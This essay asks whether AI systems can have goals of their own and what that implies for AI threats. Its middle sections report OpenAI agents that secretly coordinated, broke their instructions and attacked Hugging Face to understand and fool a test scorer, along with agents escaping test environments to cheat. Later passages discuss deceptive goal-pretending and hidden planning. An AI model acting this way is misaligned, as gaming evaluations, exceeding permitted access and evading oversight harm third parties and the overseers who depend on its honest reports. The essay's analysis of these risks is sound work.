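### Artificial curiosity

Researchers have long built a simple kind of curiosity into reinforcement learning. Suppose a program is learning to get through a maze and receives a reward only at the exit. If it moves at random, it may never reach the exit, and so never receive a reward to learn from. One solution is to add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar rooms:

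total reward = reward from the maze + β / √n

Here n is the number of times the program has visited the room, and β sets how much novelty is worth. The first visit to a room earns a bonus of β, and the hundredth earns a tenth of that. Without being told which rooms to explore, the program therefore learns to head for those it has rarely visited, and it may find the exit along the way.

Another method rewards the program for reaching situations it predicts badly. If the maze contains a television showing random static, the program can never learn to predict the static, so it may keep watching instead of looking for the exit.

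Franceschelli and Musolesi call this a "synthetic" version of intrinsic motivation, because developers merely reward the agent for exploring. But people didn't design their own curiosity either; evolution did. A more important difference is that a person can decide mazes are boring and take up the piano, while the program can choose what to explore but can't exchange its reward for another.

### How one goal leads to others

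A system can adopt subgoals without being curious. The deductive planner that had to get a block onto the floor worked out that someone would have to hold the block first. With a larger set of facts, a planner can derive subgoals that its programmers never considered.

So premise 3 is false for subgoals, even when the system only makes deductions. A sceptic can reply that these goals are not the system's own, because they depend on a goal that someone else supplied. That is true, but the sceptic's claim then applies only to final goals and perhaps to the choice of problems.

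### Who chooses the research problems

AI companies want to automate research, so they have a strong incentive to build systems that can choose good problems. But their own reports suggest that people still choose most of the problems.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. People intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

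OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that very little of it was high-level planning. This share is hard to interpret, because a decision about what to study may take two sentences, while the code for the experiment takes thousands of lines. It also depends on what researchers choose to delegate, which may be less than the agents could do.

Later that month, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. "Leads" refers to AL4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Identifying the problem is part of AL5, which Anthropic did not find in any of the work it measured.

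Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, compares degrees of initiative with the stages of a career at the company. A new employee might be asked to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one might be asked why the network slows under heavy load, and would choose how to investigate. The most senior people decide what the team should build next. According to Anthropic, people now need to give Claude only the goal, not the method, but Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

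In one of the company's projects, agents studied whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between weak supervision and training on correct answers. Two people closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

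Anthropic also tested smaller choices, using 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Models were given the work up to that point and suggested what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which had been told how the session ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51 percent of these comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64 percent. This suggests that newer models are better at choosing the next step, but it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when they had gone wrong.

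### Six days to answer a research question

An independent test had less encouraging results. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' results.

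The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled those the human authors had started with. But the human authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main problem was poor judgment about which ideas deserved more work. They tested promising hypotheses on small datasets and abandoned them when the results were disappointing. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

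Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and found nearly all the same problems. Two papers are still a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The researchers disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or judgment.

The test shows that these agents were bad at the smaller choices that any long investigation requires. It did not measure whether an agent could have found a question worth asking, because people chose both research questions.

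### What OpenAI's agents did without being asked

Agents can show far more initiative in choosing how to reach a goal. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tests. Each agent had to use one particular software weakness to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. The instructions ruled out other methods, and OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to complete as intended.

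METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents then found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents also organised themselves. One agent with an impossible task asked the others for help. About ten hours later, it passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents, some of which delegated parts of their work in turn. The notes let the project continue beyond a single agent's run, even though the model had learned nothing permanent.

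METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the flags, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* instead repeats OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

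They were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up that check, so METR thinks the agents could have gotten a perfect score just by submitting the flags.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, compared the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage so that they can replace it, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The comparison fits the way each goal led to the next:

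1. Pass the test.
2. Make the flag look properly obtained.
3. Find out how the scorer works.
4. Look for information about it at Hugging Face.

OpenAI set only the first of these goals. The agents arrived at the others themselves and chose steps they recognised as outside their task.

This complicates Deutsch's remark that AI has to obey its program, whereas people are fundamentally disobedient. The computers ran the agents' program exactly as written, but the agents broke their instructions about how to reach their goal, while still pursuing it. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of METR's report on the forum LessWrong, and that refusal also concerned the method rather than the goal.

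### Whether the agents had goals of their own

A commenter on Cotra's essay about the incident doubted that "rogue agency" was the right description. They suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. This explains most of what happened, including the attack.

It is harder to explain as a subgoal of passing the test why agents helped each other at their own expense. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra writes that they were often eager to help their peers even when this didn't particularly benefit their own task. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances so that the rest of the group could learn from the results. If agents had helped the group only in order to pass, we would expect them to stop when helping got in the way.

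Less striking explanations are possible. Some of the volunteers had already seen a flag that they thought would disqualify them, so they had little to lose by volunteering. Agents may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions. One researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, although METR did not investigate whether this caused the behaviour. If it did, the agents acted on a goal from training that nobody had given them for this test, but they hadn't chosen it in Deutsch's sense.

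The evidence about motives has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators worried that its account was too charitable. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not question. The reasoning that a model writes down may also differ from what produces its actions. But the agents kept working on the scorer long after they had the flags, which supports METR's main conclusion.

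The incident was unusually large, but not the only one of its kind. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies, and that Anthropic had described agents escaping their test environments to cheat on tasks. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their agents' work. Those agents dropped their more marketable claims when the results didn't support them.

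Premise 3 is therefore false if "goals of its own" includes subgoals, and current agents clearly take steps that nobody requested. They can also choose problems within a broad task, though often badly. Nobody has shown that a current system has chosen a final goal for itself, so the premise may still be true in the sense that matters most to Deutsch.

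## What the answer implies for threats from AI

Current systems make new plans and take steps nobody requested. Whether this makes them dangerous depends on premise 4, the claim that a system can threaten people who resist only if it has new plans and pursues them on its own initiative.

### The case for calm

Brett Hall, who hosts ToKCast, a podcast about Deutsch's ideas, has argued that fears of an AI catastrophe rest on a mistake. He criticizes, among others, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others, an April 2025 forecast written as a story. In it, AI agents speed up AI research until, by the end of 2027, they have produced a superintelligence (a system far more capable than any person) with goals its developers did not intend.

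Hall's main objection, in ToKCast's *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025), is that the forecast simply assumes AI will create knowledge by some version of "Bayesian reasoning". He finds the same assumption in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, and among people who want AI to advance faster. He attributes the assumption to a general misunderstanding of how science works.

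Deutsch argues that updating adjusts existing guesses but can't produce new ones. If AI can only update, it will never invent the technologies or schemes in such a story, and people will keep the advantage of being the only inventors.

People who find this reassuring often add Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who could describe a future discovery would already have made it. On this view, a forecast of what AI will discover by 2027 is only prophecy.

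Popper is right that we can't predict the content of discoveries, but people can sometimes predict their effects. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. He couldn't know which inventions would make this possible, but he was roughly right. *AI 2027* also relies on trends. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with a co-author, covers the growth of time horizons and effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The possibility that these trends will stop is a good reason to distrust the forecast's date, but it doesn't make the forecast meaningless.

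Hall's point about updating is true of Bayes' rule by itself. But language models can also produce guesses that nobody had listed, and even a system that never did so might be unsafe.

### Known methods may be enough

In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a program called WannaCry used the flaw to lock the files on around 200,000 computers in some 150 countries and demand payment. Hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. Many of the victims had not installed the fix.

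An AI system that used only methods like this could still do a lot of harm if it used them reliably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely, and the result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the true rate is 30 percent, an attacker making five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts on a real network may not be independent, because the first failure could alert the staff.

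The result doesn't show whether the model devised anything new along the way. That matters for judging the model's creativity, but not to the network's owner.

An intruder can succeed with known methods even though defenders know them too, because the defenders have to block every one. Suppose a company has 50 known weaknesses and a 98 percent chance of having fixed each one. The chance that it has fixed all 50 is only 36 percent.

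So premise 4 is false for ordinary crimes such as fraud and extortion. It is more plausible for the catastrophe in *AI 2027*, because nobody has a tested method for overpowering humanity. A system that tried would probably need some new ideas, even if most of its plan was familiar.

### Speed and numbers

A known method can also become more dangerous when a machine carries it out faster. Attackers learn where a software flaw is when its fix is published. If a bank takes 30 days to test and install the fix, an attacker who takes 40 days to write a working attack finishes too late to use it on the bank. If AI cuts the attacker's time to two days, the bank is exposed for 28 days, even though the attack is no more original.

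An International Monetary Fund article from May 2026, which DebateUS reposted, argues that attackers have the advantage in this race because they can find and exploit flaws faster than defenders can repair them. It adds that banks share software and service providers, so one flaw can expose many of them at once.

Suppose each of 100 banks has a 1 percent chance of a serious breach this month. If the banks all use different software and the breaches are independent, the chance that ten or more are breached is less than one in ten million. If they all use the same software, and it has a 1 percent chance of a flaw that lets attackers into every bank, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 are breached together. The average number of breaches is one in both cases, but only the shared software could plausibly bring down the whole system.

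The article also describes two protections. The most advanced AI hacking abilities are not yet widely available, and specialised financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, whose code anyone can read. According to the article, both protections will probably weaken as more organisations train capable models and as models leak.

In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that it is a fallacy to think artificial minds would be uniquely dangerous because they could run on ever better hardware. The same technology, he says, will speed up human thought. In his view, human brains can think anything an AGI can, apart from limits of speed and memory, which technology can remove.

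Even if he is right about the long run, defenders still need to be fast enough on the day of an attack. They can already use AI to find flaws before attackers do, but they still have to install each fix on every machine without breaking anything, and that can take weeks. Speed helps attackers less when their plan has to wait for something outside the computer, such as a delivery or a reply from a bank clerk.

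### Predicting the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky's idea of "Vingean uncertainty" suggests that a system without creativity could still be unpredictable, though Hall and Deutsch's argument can also give the impression that it would be predictable. Yudkowsky named the idea after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who found that he could not write convincingly about characters much more intelligent than himself.

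Yudkowsky's standard example is chess. If you could always predict a much stronger program's next move, you could play as well as the program by making that move yourself. So you can predict that it will beat you even though you can't always predict its moves.

Chess ratings make this exact. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

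1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The formula predicts the result from the players' past results and contains no information about openings or tactics.

A chess program's moves follow from its code and the position on the board, but they still surprise people, as AlphaGo's move 37 did in Go. Deutsch accepts that an AI's choices are hard to predict without running it. Someone playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves will beat them, and a bank's security staff could likewise have good reason to expect that an intruder will get in without knowing how.

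The comparison has two limits. We know how strong a chess program is because it has played thousands of games under the same rules, but no AI system has been rated in this way on its ability to defeat a government. Strength also doesn't guarantee a win from every position. A club player has a decent chance against a grandmaster who starts without a queen, and nobody can beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Defenders can therefore sometimes do without predicting the intruder's moves, if they can block enough of the ones that would matter.

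### What people can supply

Katja Grace, who researches the long-term effects of AI, offers the sceptic some support in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She imagines a system made of a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". It might tidy a house reliably, but nobody should expect it to find strange new ways of keeping the house tidy or to try to improve itself. She thinks companies may often prefer such systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

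But Grace also notes that a system without goals can do almost the same intellectual work as one with goals if a person looks at the objective and decides what to ask for. The system's lack of initiative offers no protection if that person is a criminal. People can also supply an idea the system lacks. Mathematicians developed the strategy behind the Navier–Stokes proof before OpenAI's agents completed it, and a thief with one good idea and no programming skill could use an agent in much the same way.

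Strictly speaking, this objection doesn't refute the five-step argument, which is only about AI "in its own right". But that restriction makes the argument's conclusion much less comforting than it sounds.

Agents can also do harm while pursuing a harmless goal that a person gave them. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face to pass OpenAI's test, though nobody had asked them to attack anything, so current agents already have the kind of initiative that premise 4 requires.

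Some programs have got out of control with less initiative than that. In 1988 a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but Morris realised that administrators could block it by faking a "yes", so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until thousands of machines became extremely slow. Morris said he had never intended this. His program had no ideas and chose no goals, but it harmed people who were trying to stop it.

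### If a system were creative

Suppose instead that the sceptics are wrong about creativity, or that somebody builds a machine that can invent explanations as people do. Deutsch argues that any such machine would be a person, and that AGIs "could be very dangerous—exactly as humans are".

He argues that a programmer who used rewards and punishments to keep an AGI obedient would be treating it like a slave, and that it would have a moral right to rebel. He expects that some eventually would. He therefore proposes giving AGIs full human rights and membership of an open society, whose people have no inherent tendency to violence. He still expects some AGIs to commit crimes, and wants the law to deal with them as it deals with human criminals.

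The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubted that this could work, because a machine that can restore itself from a copy has little to fear from punishment. Deutsch replies that a running copy needs hardware, so an AGI that copied itself would have to share its possessions with the copy. Courts could also fine the AGI. He compares an AGI that uses a backup to escape justice to a gangster who sends his men to commit crimes and take the blame.

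The reply works for an AGI that pays for its own computers, but one that broke into other people's machines would pass the cost on to their owners. It would also gain accomplices more easily than the gangster, who has to find and persuade recruits, because its copies would start with the same aims as the original.

Giving rights to AI systems also requires knowing which of them are people. Deutsch knows of no test for this, and thinks we will know an AGI when we see one. If we wrongly decide that a system is not a person, we may enslave someone. The opposite mistake could give money and legal protection to a program that pursues a fixed goal and has no interest in belonging to our society. Deutsch's proposal reduces the danger that oppressed minds will rebel, but it offers no protection against such a program.

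Deutsch gives another reason to think creative machines would be less dangerous than people fear. He says that the more narrowly someone forces a creative mind towards a single aim, the worse it becomes at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. As evidence, he argues that prehistoric societies trained their children to conform for hundreds of thousands of years, and almost nobody invented anything. He therefore expects a failed AGI project to end in stagnation rather than in a machine that turns the planet into paper clips, as in Bostrom's example.

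But those societies are a poor model for a machine with a single aim. According to Deutsch, they suppressed new ideas of every kind, including better ways to hunt or make tools. A machine whose only aim was to make paper clips would have good reason to adopt a better way of making them.

Deutsch's own account of chess programs also suggests that having a fixed goal doesn't make a system safe. Narrowing a program's search to serve a fixed goal stops it from inventing a new game, but it also makes the program better at winning, which is what a dangerous system would be trying to do. OpenAI's agents also solved mathematics problems that they had not chosen. Deutsch would deny that they are AGIs, but their results suggest that a system can be very inventive in pursuing a goal without being free to choose it.

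### Whether a clever system would have good goals

Bostrom's paper-clip example illustrates his orthogonality thesis, which holds that in principle more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal.

A standard model of decision-making shows why this is plausible. The expected value of an action is

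Σ P(outcome | action) × U(outcome)

where P is the probability of each outcome if the system takes the action, U is how much the system values that outcome, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes.

Suppose a system estimates that a lorry of medicine has a 90 percent chance of arriving by the coast road and a 60 percent chance by the mountain road. If its only goal is for the lorry to arrive, the coast road scores 0.9 and the mountain road 0.6, so the system chooses the coast road. If its only goal is for the lorry not to arrive, the scores are 0.1 and 0.4, so it chooses the mountain road. Better maps would improve its estimates in both cases but would not change its goal.

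The thesis is only about what is possible. To show that a system with an odd goal would be dangerous, Bostrom adds that many different final goals lead to the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In Grace's illustration, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Their goals are compatible, since everything could be a red cube, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they will compete for it.

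Deutsch would object to treating U as fixed, since he thinks a creative mind keeps revising its objectives. Some of his readers conclude that a machine that understood far more than people do would also be morally better, because it could see why murder is wrong.

But seeing why something is wrong doesn't guarantee caring about it. A con man may understand trust better than his victims do and use that understanding to exploit them. Scientific and moral progress don't always go together, either. Before 1933 Germany had won more Nobel Prizes in science than any other country, and within a decade its government was carrying out the Holocaust. Deutsch could answer that Nazi Germany had suppressed criticism and that an open society would eventually have corrected its errors, but a great deal of harm can happen before errors are corrected.

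The orthogonality thesis also has a weakness, because the same training produces both a language model's goals and its knowledge. Grace argues from this that the goals may turn out fairly human. People used to worry that a programmer who wrote down human values would forget something essential, such as our dislike of boredom. She compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and leaves out the nose. Programs that learn to draw faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, and a program that learns human values from examples may not leave out anything essential either.

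She acknowledges the main exception, which is that a system that understood its situation might only pretend to have the goals its developers wanted. Its real goals could then be almost anything. She also says nobody knows how close to human values is close enough.

Bostrom's thesis undermines the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be kind, but it gives no reason to expect a hostile one. Deutsch may still be right about machines that can revise all their goals. The more worrying case is a system that invents new methods but keeps whatever goal its training produced.

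### Machines that are not smart enough

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, argues instead in *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (2017) that the real threat comes from machines that are "too dumb". He thinks that when people see a program beat the world's best Go players, they assume it must be clever in other ways. They then trust such programs with cases the programs can't handle. For example, a diagnostic program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease it doesn't cover, and harm the patient.

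Bundy thinks machines like this mostly threaten individuals, but he makes an exception for weapons. In 1983 the American government proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a network of satellites that would detect Soviet missiles and destroy them with lasers. The system would have had only seconds to react, too little time for a person to check its decision. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack. Bundy and many other computer scientists warned that the most likely outcome was a false alarm that started a nuclear war.

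A missile system that mistakes the moon for an attack could kill millions of people without a new plan or any initiative, which makes it a direct counterexample to premise 4. An accident on that scale is still a serious threat from AI, even if the five-step argument excludes accidents.

Bundy rejected the idea of intelligence as a single scale. He was right that abilities would be uneven, but he also expected a "zoo" of different machines, each good at a narrow task, and that part of his case has not held up. The same language model can now write software, prove theorems and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, though a general system can still have surprising gaps.

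In practice, one system can also be both too smart and too dumb, which Bundy's contrast between the two overlooks. The agents in the July incident were capable enough to break into a company, but doing so gained them nothing because they had misunderstood how OpenAI would score the test. The break-in depended on both their capability and their poor judgment.

Bundy proposes making AI systems recognise the limits of their competence and warn their users. This would also help with agents, since models do not always detect that a task is impossible. For example, o1-preview produced plans for unsolvable puzzles. An agent that keeps trying an impossible task has more reason to look for a way round the rules than one that reports the problem and stops.

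### What present systems show about later ones

Some people who fear advanced AI have long accepted much of the reassuring view of language models. They argue that they have always feared systems that resemble humans. Humans can plot in secret, deceive one another, and fight over small differences in values, and a machine that did the same with greater ability could defeat us. If language models can't do these things, their harmlessness shows only that they are a different kind of system from the one feared.

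According to this argument, whatever keeps a language model from plotting also keeps it from doing the most valuable kinds of work, such as founding a new science, and companies are trying to remove that limit. A seemingly small change to a familiar design could make the old evidence of safety irrelevant, as adding an engine to a bicycle would, and the developer might not notice.

This is a sound warning about extrapolating from one design to another, but it doesn't show that later systems will be dangerous. If we can learn almost nothing about later systems from present ones, then the bad behaviour of present systems is no more informative than their good behaviour.

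The fear may also be impossible to disprove, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say that critics who accuse them of endangering the world share no standard argument for them to answer.

People who use the argument could answer this complaint by saying in advance which change would matter. One candidate is the number of steps a model can plan without writing them down, because developers have at least some chance to read a long plan if the model has to write it out. GPT-5.4 managed seven unwritten steps. If a later model could manage hundreds, evidence from systems that had to plan in writing would be much less reassuring.

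The claim that present systems are harmless also needs revising. Its proponents expected that language models, however large, would never be able to pursue a goal against people's wishes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on language models and did much of their reasoning in plain text, so they did not need hidden planning inside the model.

### Precautions for different systems

A system that only recombines what it has learned is the easiest to defend against, because its methods are already known. Defending against it is mostly routine work, such as installing fixes and checking unusual payments, though that work can still fail, as it did in the WannaCry attack.

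A system that searches for an answer needs a way to test its guesses, and a defender can sometimes take that away. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities, and a program could test them all in an instant if it were allowed to. A cash machine that keeps the card after three wrong guesses cuts a thief's chance to 3 in 10,000, however he chooses his guesses.

This doesn't work when attackers can test their ideas in private. Anyone with a copy of a program can attack it millions of times on their own computer, and the owner will learn nothing until the attack is ready. Defenders then have to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Companies can give defenders more time by limiting who may use the most capable models, but the International Monetary Fund article warns that such temporary limits are unlikely to replace lasting defences.

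A list of known attack methods will always be incomplete against a system that can invent new ones. Defenders can instead limit what any intruder could achieve. A hospital that keeps a copy of its records on a disconnected drive can recover them even if nobody works out how the attacker got in. A bank can delay every large transfer, whatever reason the customer gives. Requiring a person to approve irreversible actions also helps, although a system good at deception might persuade that person to approve them.

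The same model can fit more than one of these descriptions. A language model that answers a single question may only recombine, but it can search once a developer connects it to tools and a test suite. The precautions therefore have to fit both how the model works and what people let it do. Each row of the table adds to the precautions in the rows above it.

| What the system can do | Threats it can pose | Precautions that fit |
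|---|---|---|
| Recombine learned patterns | Familiar frauds and break-ins, at high speed and against many targets; serious mistakes in unfamiliar cases | Install fixes quickly, block known methods, avoid relying on one shared program, and have the system pass difficult cases to a person |
| Search with a checker | Undiscovered flaws in software; unexpected sequences of permitted actions; unrequested steps towards an assigned goal | Limit the number of attempts, search for flaws first, and restrict access to capable models and the tools they can use |
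| Invent explanations and methods | Methods that nobody has listed; new forms of deception; inventive pursuit of a harmful goal | Keep disconnected backups, separate important systems, delay irreversible actions, and decide in advance how to recognise and treat a machine that may be a person |
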